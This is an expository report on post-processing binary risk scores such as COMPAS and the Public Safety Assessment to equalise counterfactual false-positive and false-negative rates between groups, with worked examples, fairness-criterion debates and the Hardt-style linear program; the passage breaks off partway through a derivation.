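# Post-processing a risk score to equalise counterfactual error rates, and what it costs in accuracy

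## Risk scores, interventions and two kinds of error

A risk assessment instrument is a statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to have a bad outcome, such as a new arrest or a medical emergency, to help someone decide whether to intervene. American judges see these scores at bail hearings, child-welfare staff see them when choosing which reports of neglect to investigate, and doctors see them on the ward. An instrument can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of errors, with too many false alarms in one group and too many missed cases in the other.

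Post-processing changes a risk assessment instrument's outputs without changing the instrument itself. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) develops a version that randomly flips some high-risk labels to low and some low-risk labels to high. The probability of a flip depends on the person's group and original label, and is set so that the two groups' error rates differ by no more than a chosen amount. These error rates are counterfactual, meaning they compare the label with what would happen to the person if nobody intervened. Post-processing usually makes the score less accurate overall.

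### Who sees the score, and who can change it

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the instruments used at bail hearings. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. It uses nine facts about a defendant, including age, pending charges and past failures to appear, to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. Each locality then uses its own table to match the scores to conditions of release, according to *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports courts that use the tool. The judge usually knows much more than the score, including the strength of the evidence, the defendant's job, housing and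 family, and the arguments of both sides. APPR stresses that the judge always makes the final decision.

Since 2016, the Department of Human Services (DHS) in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has given a risk score from 1 to 20 to the staff who screen calls about possible child abuse or neglect. These staff decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means opening an investigation. The current model estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes two automatic defaults. A report defaults to an investigation if it scores 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the household. It defaults to no investigation if it scores 12 or less and every child is aged seven or over. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The investigator assigned to the case never sees the score.

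Medicine has the same structure. A model warns that a patient may deteriorate, and a doctor decides whether to treat.

In each setting a person reads the score and makes the decision, and that person may give the score little attention. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores, considered very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match. Equal error rates in a score therefore do not guarantee equal treatment by the people who read it.

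Those people often cannot rebuild the score either. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that COMPAS, a commercial instrument for predicting reoffending, draws on 137 questions, and that its maker, Northpointe, considers the specific calculations proprietary. The PSA's scoring rules are public, but APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) tells courts not to alter the nine factors, their point values or the scaling. Read strictly, that rule would also stop a court from flipping a PSA score before reporting it, so any correction would have to come later, in how the court uses the score. Allegheny County has had more freedom to change its tool. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county commissioned the tool from an outside team led from Auckland University of Technology. Later versions dropped one of the two outcomes that the first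 version predicted. Few agencies will find it easy to do the same. Mishler and colleagues expect that developing new, fairer instruments would be costly, and perhaps infeasible as policy.

### The outcome that nobody sees

This report uses the following notation. The group, $A$, is 0 or 1. The input score, $S$, is the existing binary prediction, 1 for high risk and 0 for low. (A score with more than two values must first be split at a cut-off; Mishler and colleagues count COMPAS scores of 5 to 10 as high.) The decision, $D$, is 1 if someone intervenes and 0 if not. The observed outcome, $Y$, is 1 if the bad event happens and 0 if not.

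Each person also has two potential outcomes. The untreated outcome, $Y^0$, is what would happen without the intervention, and $Y^1$ is what would happen with it. For anyone with $D=0$, the observed $Y$ is $Y^0$; for anyone with $D=1$, it is $Y^1$. The other one stays unknown for good. Take eight invented defendants, where $D=1$ means detention before trial and $Y=1$ means a new arrest before trial:

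| Person | Group $A$ | Score $S$ | Decision $D$ | Observed $Y$ | $Y^0$ (if released) | $Y^1$ (if detained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Dee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| Eve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Finn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| Gus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| Hana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 |

Every row has one question mark. The ones in the $Y^0$ column cause the problem, because the decision-maker wants to know $Y^0$. A judge, for example, wants to know what a defendant would do if released. Mishler and colleagues point out that a call screener has to screen in any child in apparent danger, however likely or unlikely an investigation is to help. For that reason, many instruments give no separate estimate of $Y^1$.

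In this report, a "counterfactual" changes only the decision $D$ and keeps the person's group fixed. Some fairness researchers also use the word when they ask what the same person's score would have been had they belonged to another race.

### Two error rates and two gaps

Suppose we could fill in the missing $Y^0$ entries and found that Ben and Gus would have been arrested again if released, while Ana and Hana would not. We could then count the score's mistakes.

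The counterfactual false-positive rate (cFPR) of group $a$ is

$$\text{cFPR}(S,a) = P(S=1 \mid Y^0=0,\ A=a).$$

A group's counterfactual false positive rate is the share of its members with a high-risk label among those who would be fine without the intervention. In group 0, the people who would be fine are Ana and Carl, and only Ana has the label, so the rate is 1/2. In group 1, they are Eve and Hana, and neither has the label, so the rate is 0.

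The counterfactual false-negative rate (cFNR) is

$$\text{cFNR}(S,a) = P(S=0 \mid Y^0=1,\ A=a),$$

or, among people in the group for whom the bad event would happen without the intervention, the share with a low-risk label. Ben and Dee both have high-risk labels, which gives group 0 a rate of 0. Of Finn and Gus only Gus does, so group 1 has a rate of 1/2. (Had the count used the observed $Y$, Ben would have gone down as a false alarm merely because he was in jail.)

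The consequences of each error depend on the setting. At a bail hearing, a false positive may put someone in jail who would have stayed out of trouble. On a child-welfare hotline, a false positive may send an investigator to a safe home, and a false negative may leave a child in danger.

The error-rate gaps subtract the rate of group 1 from that of group 0:

$$\Delta^+ = \text{cFPR}(S,0) - \text{cFPR}(S,1), \qquad \Delta^- = \text{cFNR}(S,0) - \text{cFNR}(S,1).$$

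A positive $\Delta^+$ means that group 0 has the higher false positive rate, and a positive $\Delta^-$ means that it has the higher false negative rate. For the eight defendants, $\Delta^+$ is 1/2 and $\Delta^-$ is −1/2.

Counterfactual equalized odds is the condition that both gaps are zero. Written as a statement about probability it is

$$S \perp A \mid Y^0,$$

which means that among people with the same untreated outcome, knowing the group gives no further help in guessing the label. Mishler and colleagues work with a looser version, since exact equality can cost so much accuracy that the score stops being useful. It has two constraint levels, $\epsilon^+$ and $\epsilon^-$, each between 0 and 1, and it requires

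$$|\Delta^+| \le \epsilon^+ \quad\text{and}\quad |\Delta^-| \le \epsilon^-.$$

These are the largest gaps the designer will tolerate in either direction. A value of 0.05 allows the two groups' rates to differ by up to five percentage points, 0 requires them to be equal, and 1 imposes no constraint.

### Three families of criteria, and the COMPAS dispute

Equalized odds is one criterion for a fair score. Most statistical criteria for group fairness belong to one of three families, and each family has an observed version, which uses $Y$, and a counterfactual version, which uses $Y^0$.

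- Independence, $S \perp A$: both groups receive high-risk labels at the same rate, whatever their outcomes.
- Separation, $S \perp A \mid Y^0$: people with the same outcome receive high-risk labels at the same rate in both groups. For a binary score this is equalized odds.
- Sufficiency, $Y^0 \perp A \mid S$: people with the same label face the same risk in both groups, so that "high risk" means the same thing for everyone.

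The second and third came into public conflict in May 2016. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The figures appear in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black and 23 per cent of white defendants had scores above "low". Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of black and 48 per cent of white defendants had low scores. Angwin and colleagues called the instrument biased. Northpointe replied that it was racially neutral, because a high score was right about equally often for both groups (63 per cent of the time for black defendants, 59 for white). A later check of the data, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019),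 found that ProPublica had reported an overall reoffending rate of 45.1 per cent when the correct figure was 36.2. That error also distorts the predictive values, but it has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the racial disparity in those rates remains.

The two sides were applying different criteria, and COMPAS could not have met both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of high-risk labels that turn out right. Then

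$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no false positives.

The base rates of reoffending in Chouldechova's Broward data were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Suppose that there are 1,000 people in each group, and that in both groups the score misses 40 per cent of reoffenders and 60 per cent of its high-risk labels are right. Of the black defendants, 510 reoffend and the score correctly labels 306 of them high-risk. Those 306 are 60 per cent of the high-risk labels, so another 204 labels go to people who do not reoffend. There are 490 such people, which makes the false-positive rate 42 per cent. Of the white defendants, 390 reoffend and the score correctly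 labels 234 of them. It also wrongly labels 156 of the 610 who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 26 per cent. The gap comes from the base rates alone, and the same arithmetic applies with $Y^0$ in place of $Y$.

That December, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four groups of scholars had reached this conclusion independently. Chouldechova also reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The share of high-risk labels that were correct stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 per cent for black defendants. A high-risk label then meant a higher risk for black defendants than for white defendants, which sufficiency rules out. Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

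A designer therefore has to choose, and Mishler and colleagues choose separation because it may prevent a disparity in detention. Among defendants who would not reoffend if released, judges might detain black defendants more often than white ones. Equalized odds prevents this if judges rely only on the score and on other information that is unrelated to both score and group among people with the same $Y^0$. This condition is demanding, since judges also hear about jobs, housing and family ties. Mishler and colleagues add that the disparity can still be small if the condition nearly holds or if judges rely mostly on the score. Independence and sufficiency do not rule out the disparity even when the condition holds exactly.

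A designer can impose the chosen criterion at three points. Pre-processing alters the training data to remove bias before a model is fitted. In-processing, or training under constraints, builds the fairness requirement into the fitting. Post-processing adjusts the predictions of a finished model, and it is the only option for a court or agency that has no access to the internals of its instrument. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a post-processing method in 2016 for observed outcomes, and Mishler and colleagues extended it to $Y^0$ and tried it on the COMPAS scores from Broward County. Calculating how often to change labels requires detailed records of past cases, but applying the adjustment to a new person requires only that person's group and original label.

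## Why observed outcomes give the wrong error rates

An agency would decide how often to change labels using records of $Y$, which can differ from $Y^0$ for anyone with $D=1$. When an intervention prevents the bad event, a person who was at high risk has the same recorded outcome as a person who was never at risk.

This distorts both error rates. The observed false-positive rate counts that person's high-risk label as a mistake, as with Ben among the eight defendants. The observed false-negative rate covers only people with $Y=1$, so it excludes such people and cannot show whether the score would identify them as high-risk next time. If one group has had more help, or more effective help, its error rates are more distorted and the comparison between groups is wrong.

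Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, describe a school that offers tutoring at the same time as girls' sports practice, so only boys get tutors. Every tutored student passes the exam. Suppose a score perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor. Its counterfactual false-positive rate is zero for both boys and girls. But the boys it flagged who then got tutors all passed, so they count as false positives in the observed data, and the score looks biased against boys. The same happens if boys and girls get tutors equally often but the tutoring only helps boys. Adjusting the score to remove this apparent bias would make its predictions worse.

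### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues looked for the same problem in over 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, each with more than 1,000 recorded features. They trained two models to predict whether someone would refer the family to the hotline again within six months. The observational model learned from all the calls. The counterfactual model learned only from calls that staff had screened out, so it estimated the risk of a new referral if nobody investigated. (They avoided removal from home, which the county's current tool predicts, because it shows up only after an investigation and so says nothing direct about $Y^0$.)

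The models' ranking depended on how performance was measured. The observational model performed better against observed outcomes, but the two performed equally well on the screened-out calls alone. Coston and colleagues then estimated performance against $Y^0$ for all calls with a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the decision with a model of the outcome and assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both. By this measure, the counterfactual model performed better, and the observational model underestimated the risk in families that staff had investigated.

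The counterfactual model's risk estimates were also well calibrated against $Y^0$ for both black and white families. But they looked poorly calibrated across racial groups when compared with observed outcomes, because staff were more likely to investigate black families and investigation lowered the risk.

Nobody can see the true $Y^0$, so the doubly robust estimates could be wrong. As a check, Coston and colleagues compared the models' scores with what social workers later did in each case. If the workers judge risk reasonably well, the children they removed from home should have the highest scores and the screened-out children the lowest. The counterfactual model's scores followed that order, but the observational model put more high-risk cases among the screened-out calls than in any other group. At the current investigation rate of about half of all calls, the counterfactual model would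 have flagged 73 per cent of the cases that ended in removal, and the observational model just over half.

The counterfactual model ranked cases by the chance of removal better than the observational model, scoring 0.62 against 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For whether a family would be accepted for services, the scores were 0.63 and 0.40. The observational model, which looked better on the observed record, therefore did worse than chance at finding the families that social workers worried about most. This check relies on the workers' judgement, and a model that agrees with them may share their biases.

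### What happens when a method equalises the observed rates

The hotline data could not show the effect of a fairness correction, because the base rates and error rates were already balanced by race. Coston and colleagues used simulated data instead, where they also knew both potential outcomes.

Coston and colleagues generated 100,000 people in two groups of about equal size. In each group, about 40 per cent would have the bad outcome without the intervention. The intervention cut each person's risk by 90 per cent, but reached 71 per cent of group 1 and only 40 per cent of group 0. A model of $Y^0$ started with equal counterfactual error rates in the two groups. They then applied an existing post-processing method that equalises the observed rates. The rates below are "generalised", meaning they average predicted probabilities instead of counting labels.

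| | Counterfactual false negatives | Counterfactual false positives | Observed false negatives | Observed false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, before | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Group 1, before | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Group 0, after | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Group 1, after | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The method removed a gap of 0.02 in the observed false-negative rate but created a gap of 0.06 in the counterfactual one. Group 0, which had already been getting less help, fared worse. The harm depends on the strength of the intervention. When the intervention cut risk by 70 per cent instead of 90, the gap in the counterfactual false-negative rate was 0.01 both before and after the correction.

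Coston and colleagues also prove when the two criteria agree. A score with equal observed error rates has equal counterfactual ones only if a certain balance holds between the groups' outcomes and interventions. These conditions are enough to guarantee it:

$$Y\perp A,\qquad Y^0\perp A,\qquad D\perp A\mid S,Y^0,\qquad (Y^1,S,D)\perp A.$$

The last condition alone requires that both groups get the intervention equally often, get high-risk labels equally often and do equally well under the intervention. If the groups were that similar, an agency would have little reason to correct the score. The balance could hold without these conditions, but only if several unrelated quantities happened to cancel out.

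### The tutoring example

Mishler and colleagues built a school example in which the size of the error can be calculated by hand. Here $D=1$ means a student gets a tutor and $Y=1$ means the student fails. Group 0 is a minority that makes up 30 per cent of students. Without tutors, 40 per cent of the minority and 20 per cent of the majority would fail. Among these students, who need a tutor, 60 per cent of those in the minority and 40 per cent of those in the majority already get one. Among students who do not need a tutor, 30 per cent of those in the minority and 20 per cent of those in the majority get one anyway. Tutoring never causes a failure.

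The district adopts a score that satisfies equalized odds on observed outcomes. In both groups, it labels 10% of the students who pass high risk and misses 20% of those who fail. Let $q$ be the chance that a student who would fail without a tutor passes with one.

In a group of 1,000 minority students with $q = 0.5$, 400 need a tutor and 240 of those have one. Tutoring enables half of the 240 to pass, so 120 of the 400 pass and 280 fail. The score flags 80 per cent of the 280, or 224 students. It flags 10 per cent of the 120, or 12 students, the same rate as for other students who pass. In total, it flags 236 of the 400 students who need a tutor, or 59 per cent.

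In a majority group of the same size, 200 students need a tutor. Of these, 80 have one, and 40 of them pass because of it. The score flags 128 of the 160 who fail and 4 of the 40 who pass, so it flags 132 of the 200 students who need a tutor, or 66 per cent.

The general formula follows the same steps. Write $o_a$ for the share of students in group $a$ who already get a tutor, among those who need one. Of the students who need a tutor, a share $o_a q$ pass because they have one, and the rest fail. The counterfactual true-positive rate, which is 1 minus the cFNR, is therefore

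$$P(S=1\mid Y^0=1,A=a)=0.8\,(1-o_a q)+0.1\,o_a q=0.8-0.7\,o_a q.$$

With $o_0=0.6$ and $o_1=0.4$, that gives $0.8-0.42q$ for the minority and $0.8-0.28q$ for the majority.

| Chance that tutoring works ($q$) | Minority students found | Majority students found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The two groups' counterfactual false-negative rates are equal only when tutoring has no effect. As tutoring becomes more effective, the score misses more students in both groups and the gap between the groups widens. The minority group has the higher rate because more of its students had already been tutored. The counterfactual false-positive rate stays at 0.1 in both groups, so they differ only in false negatives.

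Now suppose the school follows the score exactly, so that $D=S$. (Real decision-makers rarely follow a score this closely.) The share of minority students in need who get a tutor changes from 0.6 to $0.8-0.42q$, which is below 0.6 once $q$ passes about 0.48. Mishler and colleagues put this threshold slightly higher, at 0.5. The same share for the majority rises from 0.4 to at least 0.52, whatever the value of $q$. A score that passes the usual fairness test can therefore take tutors from the group with the greater need and give more to the other group.

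The derivation assumes that tutoring works equally well in both groups, and as well for the students who had tutors as it would have for those who did not. It also assumes that the observed error rates stay at 0.1 and 0.2 whatever the value of $q$. The strongest assumption is that $S\perp Y^0\mid A,Y$, which means that among students in one group with the same observed result, the score is unrelated to who needed help. Mishler and colleagues say that this would hold for a score that predicts $Y$ very well. A real score might still be higher for rescued students, for example because they had poor grades the year before. If it flagged 30 per cent of rescued students instead of 10, the rates at $q=0.5$ would be 0.65 and 0.70, and the gap would shrink from seven percentage points to five.

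### The other "counterfactual fairness"

Much of the research on fairness uses "counterfactual" for a change of group, not of decision. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair to a person if it would have given the same prediction had that person belonged to another group. Let $X$ be the other recorded facts about the person and $U$ the background factors that nobody records. The predictor $S$ is counterfactually fair if, for every $x$, $a$, $a'$ and $s$,

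$$P(S_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=s\mid X=x,A=a)=P(S_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=s\mid X=x,A=a).$$

Both sides describe the same person, with features $x$ and group $a$. Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, a set of equations for how group and background $U$ produce everything else. An analyst infers $U$ from the person's actual record, changes the group to $a'$ in the equations, then recalculates everything the group affects, including the prediction.

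The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that group membership does not influence. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars, and one racial group also likes red cars but drives no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour then overcharges that group, even if it never looks at race. A fair insurer would estimate aggressiveness, $U$, and price on that.

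Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students. They believed that race and sex had biased both the entrance-exam scores and the earlier grades, so they inferred a hidden "knowledge" variable and predicted from that. The root-mean-square error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all features. A version with stronger causal assumptions had an error of 0.918.

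In risk assessment, a counterfactually fair score might have to discard most of the information that predicts risk, because race may influence nearly all of it, including a person's prior record. Coston and colleagues add that such a score can miss people who need help. A girl may be likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Scoring her as if she had always been a boy might suggest that she needs no tutor. Mishler and colleagues make the same point about child welfare, where a screener has to act on the danger a child is in now, regardless of what it would have been if the child were of another race.

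### Post-processing for a change of group

Several methods pursue this second kind of fairness by adjusting a finished model. Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2023), in *Adjusting Machine Learning Decisions for Equal Opportunity and Counterfactual Fairness*, did so with a causal model of the decisions. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, do without a causal model. They run the model twice for each person, once with each group label and everything else unchanged, and average the results:

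$$\hat f(x)=\tfrac12\big(f(x,0)+f(x,1)\big).$$

They tested this with three kinds of model on three standard datasets, including COMPAS. The method reduced the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions by up to 38 per cent and the average difference in error rates by up to 45 per cent. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. Those error rates are calculated from observed outcomes, so they have the same weakness as the tutoring score.

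Averaging also removes only the direct effect of the group label, so it changes nothing if the model does not take the group as an input. It can even make a fair model unfair. In a simple version of the red-car example, let the taste for red cars be $X=A+U$ and let accident risk be $U$. A model that uses both $X$ and $A$ learns to predict $X-A=U$, so it is counterfactually fair. The average of its two runs is $X-\tfrac12=A+U-\tfrac12$, so group 1 would pay more than group 0 for the same accident risk.

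Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, keep more of the causal idea. They assume that each person has a hidden trait $V$, such as ability, that is unrelated to group and that an analyst can recover from the person's features. Under their causal model, counterfactual fairness then means that people with the same $V$ have the same distribution of predictions in every group. To adjust predicted grades, for example, their method ranks a student's predicted grade among students of the same group and ability. It then finds the predicted grade at that rank among students of that ability in each group, and averages these grades, weighted by group size. If the groups are equally large, and the 70th percentile for students of a given ability is 3.0 among girls and 3.4 among boys, then a girl or boy of that ability at the 70th percentile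 for their group gets 3.2.

Since ability is continuous, the method sorts people into bands of similar ability. With $n$ people in the sample, the bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks at about $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes roughly eight times as many people. On the law-school data, with $V$ from a causal model like Kusner's, the method cut unfairness to 1 per cent of its original level and raised the typical error by 5 per cent. With $V$ from a neural network, the error hardly rose, but 20 per cent of the unfairness remained. Each of these results was calculated as if its own estimate of $V$ were correct. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist if $V$ is still related to group or is poorly estimated.

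More data may not solve that problem. According to Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, nobody can reliably achieve counterfactual fairness, even with infinite data, without assumptions that make the counterfactuals identifiable. They state such assumptions and give a method whose estimates of the counterfactuals approach the right answer as the data grow. The method then penalises unfairness while the model trains, so it would not help a court that cannot retrain its instrument.

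Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows why counterfactual fairness can't be established without assumptions. Silva compares two causal models. In one, a person would keep the same $U$ after a change of group. In the other, the person would have a different $U$, drawn from the same distribution. No experiment can tell the two models apart, yet a score based on $U$ is counterfactually fair only in the first. Checking counterfactual equalized odds requires only the distribution of $Y^0$ among people in each group with each score, which a trial that assigned the intervention at random would reveal.

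### Whether a counterfactual of race makes sense

Some critics reject the question of what would have happened had a person been of another race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that to treat race as a clearly defined "treatment" applied to otherwise identical people, researchers have to reduce it to outward signs such as skin colour or a name. On this view, race is a social category, and making people otherwise identical removes many of the differences that make it one. The objection does not depend on whether researchers can change someone's race.

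Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, uses a prosecutor reading arrest files to illustrate the difficulty of varying only race. Two files record the same details apart from race, including an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. The black arrestee is typical of the neighbourhood and the white arrestee is unusual, so the files differ in more than race. If the white arrestee's file instead gives a rich, largely white neighbourhood, the comparison is more realistic but no longer holds everything else equal.

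Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, direct the objection at Kusner's definition. They ask which theory of race would allow an algorithm to switch a person's race without changing anything else about them. If races do not exist, there is nothing to switch. If race is a product of history and power, it cannot be cleanly separated from the rest of a person's life. The remaining option is to treat race as a biological attribute, a view they consider scientifically outdated.

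Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They call it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, and they treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. Experimenters already change the names on job applications, for example. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, similarly replies that many tests for discrimination manipulate a signal of race rather than race itself. This is a good defence of the job-application experiments but a weaker one of Kusner's definition. That definition depends on how a person's grades, record and neighbourhood would have differed after a whole life in another group, which changing a name on a form does not show.

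Leavitt replies to the critics' premise that defining an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. The effect can be defined as the difference between a decision-maker's responses to two files, $y(1,v)-y(0,v')$, where $v$ and $v'$ are the non-racial details. A researcher may keep those details the same or let them differ as they typically do between the groups. Both comparisons are well defined but can give different answers. In data from an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Leavitt finds that Hispanic voters favour a Hispanic candidate when the other details vary with ethnicity, but not when they are held equal. Someone still has to choose the comparison and defend it. Like Weinberger's reply, Leavitt's concerns how a decision-maker responds to two different people, rather than one person in two worlds as in Kusner's definition.

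Counterfactual equalized odds does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. A judge can either release or detain the same defendant, and the defendant's recorded race stays the same in both cases. The criterion still depends on how the records classify people, because reclassifying them can change both error-rate gaps.

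## How random changes to a fixed score equalise its errors

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to change a score's labels at random so that two groups have the same error rates at the lowest possible loss. The counterfactual method of Mishler and colleagues also builds on their geometry. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), such post-processing has since become a standard tool, often a first step before researchers pursue other aims.

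The method is easiest to follow with numbers. Take an invented score and two groups of equal size:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with $Y^0=1$ | 50% | 30% |
| cFPR | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| cFNR | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The score raises more false alarms in group 0 and misses more cases in group 1, so $\Delta^+=0.2$ and $\Delta^-=-0.2$. Suppose for now that an agency using the score knows these figures exactly. (In reality it has to estimate them from past decisions.)

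### The error rates that random changes can reach

Hardt and colleagues plot each group as a point, with its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true-positive rate (1 minus the false-negative rate) on the vertical axis. Group 0 is at (0.4, 0.7) and group 1 is at (0.2, 0.5). A perfect score would be in the top left corner, at (0, 1). A score that flags people at random is somewhere on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because it flags safe and risky people at the same rate.

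If the agency may use only a person's group and label, and may not toss a coin, it has four possible rules for each group:

| Rule | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label everyone low risk | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Keep every label | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| Reverse every label | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.5) |
| Label everyone high risk | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Random changes let the agency reach the points in between. If it changes a random half of group 0's high-risk labels to low-risk and leaves the existing low-risk labels alone, both of the group's rates halve, and its point moves to (0.2, 0.35), halfway to (0, 0).

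More generally, let $\theta_{a,0}$ be the probability that someone in group $a$ with a low-risk label ends up with a high-risk one, and let $\theta_{a,1}$ be the probability that someone with a high-risk label keeps it. If the group starts at $(x,y)$, it moves to

$$(x',y')=\theta_{a,0}\,(1-x,\;1-y)+\theta_{a,1}\,(x,\;y).$$

As the two probabilities range from 0 to 1, the new point covers a parallelogram with the four rules at its corners. Hardt and colleagues prove that derived predictors, meaning those that use only the group, the input score and chance, can reach exactly the points in this region.

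The parallelogram narrows as the score becomes less accurate, and it collapses onto the diagonal if the score does no better than guessing. For a score that does better than guessing, the original point is the corner nearest the top left. Random changes can therefore lower one of a group's error rates only by raising the other.

### Why exact equality needs chance

Two groups have equal error rates when they are at the same point, which must lie in both parallelograms. Without randomisation, each group can reach only the four corners of its parallelogram. In the example, the two groups' corners coincide only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where everyone gets the same label regardless of score.

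Scores that are not binary can present the same difficulty. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) prove that a deterministic predictor, even one that may use every recorded feature, can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on how the features, groups and outcomes are distributed. A randomised predictor can satisfy it under mild assumptions while still carrying some information.

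In the example, the two parallelograms overlap in a smaller one with corners at (0, 0), (1/3, 7/12), (1, 1) and (2/3, 5/12). The agency wants the point in this overlap with the lowest loss. Overall, 60 per cent of people have $Y^0=0$ and 40 per cent have $Y^0=1$, so with equal cost weights a common point $(x,y)$ has a loss of

$$0.6\,x+0.4\,(1-y).$$

This expression is linear, so its lowest value over the overlap occurs at a corner. The four corners, in the order above, have losses of 0.4, 0.367, 0.6 and 0.633. The second is the lowest, at (1/3, 7/12), where both groups have a false-positive rate of 1/3 and a false-negative rate of 5/12.

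Two edges cross at that corner. One runs from (0, 0) to group 0's original point, along $y=1.75x$. The other runs from group 1's original point to (1, 1), along $y=0.375+0.625x$. Group 0 moves down its edge to reach the corner, which gives it fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Group 1 moves up its edge, which has the opposite effect.

The result is different when both error rates are lower for one group. Suppose group 0 is at (0.2, 0.8) and group 1 is at (0.3, 0.6), with both outcomes equally common. Group 1's whole parallelogram then lies inside group 0's, and the best common point is group 1's current position. The agency therefore equalises the error rates entirely by making more mistakes about group 0. It leaves group 1's labels alone, but in group 0 it changes 20 per cent of the low-risk labels to high and 30 per cent of the high-risk labels to low. This raises group 0's false-positive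 rate from 0.2 to 0.3 and its false-negative rate from 0.2 to 0.4.

### The counterfactual linear program

Mishler and colleagues collect the four probabilities in one vector,

$$\theta=(\theta_{0,0},\,\theta_{0,1},\,\theta_{1,0},\,\theta_{1,1}),$$

and write $S_\theta$ for the derived predictor. The first subscript is the group and the second is the input score. The vector $(0,1,0,1)$ leaves every label as it was. The loss is

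$$\mathcal L(S_\theta)=w^+P(Y^0=0,\,S_\theta=1)+w^-P(Y^0=1,\,S_\theta=0),$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the costs of a false positive and a false negative.

To see that the loss is linear in $\theta$, start by labelling everyone low risk. Every person with $Y^0=1$ is then a false negative, and the loss is $w^-P(Y^0=1)$. Now raise $\theta_{a,s}$, which gives high-risk labels to some people in group $a$ with score $s$. Each new label costs $w^+$ if the person has $Y^0=0$ and saves $w^-$ if the person has $Y^0=1$. The coefficient of $\theta_{a,s}$ is therefore

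$$\beta_{a,s}=w^+P(A=a,S=s,Y^0=0)-w^-P(A=a,S=s,Y^0=1),$$

and the loss is $\theta^T\beta+w^-P(Y^0=1)$. The second term does not depend on $\theta$, so the agency can ignore it when it looks for the minimum.

The error rates follow from a similar count. The coin depends only on group and input score, so among people who share both, it is unrelated to $Y^0$. Consider the people in group $a$ with $Y^0=0$. A share $\text{cFPR}(S,a)$ of them had a high-risk label, which each keeps with probability $\theta_{a,1}$. The rest had a low-risk label, which becomes high with probability $\theta_{a,0}$. Hence

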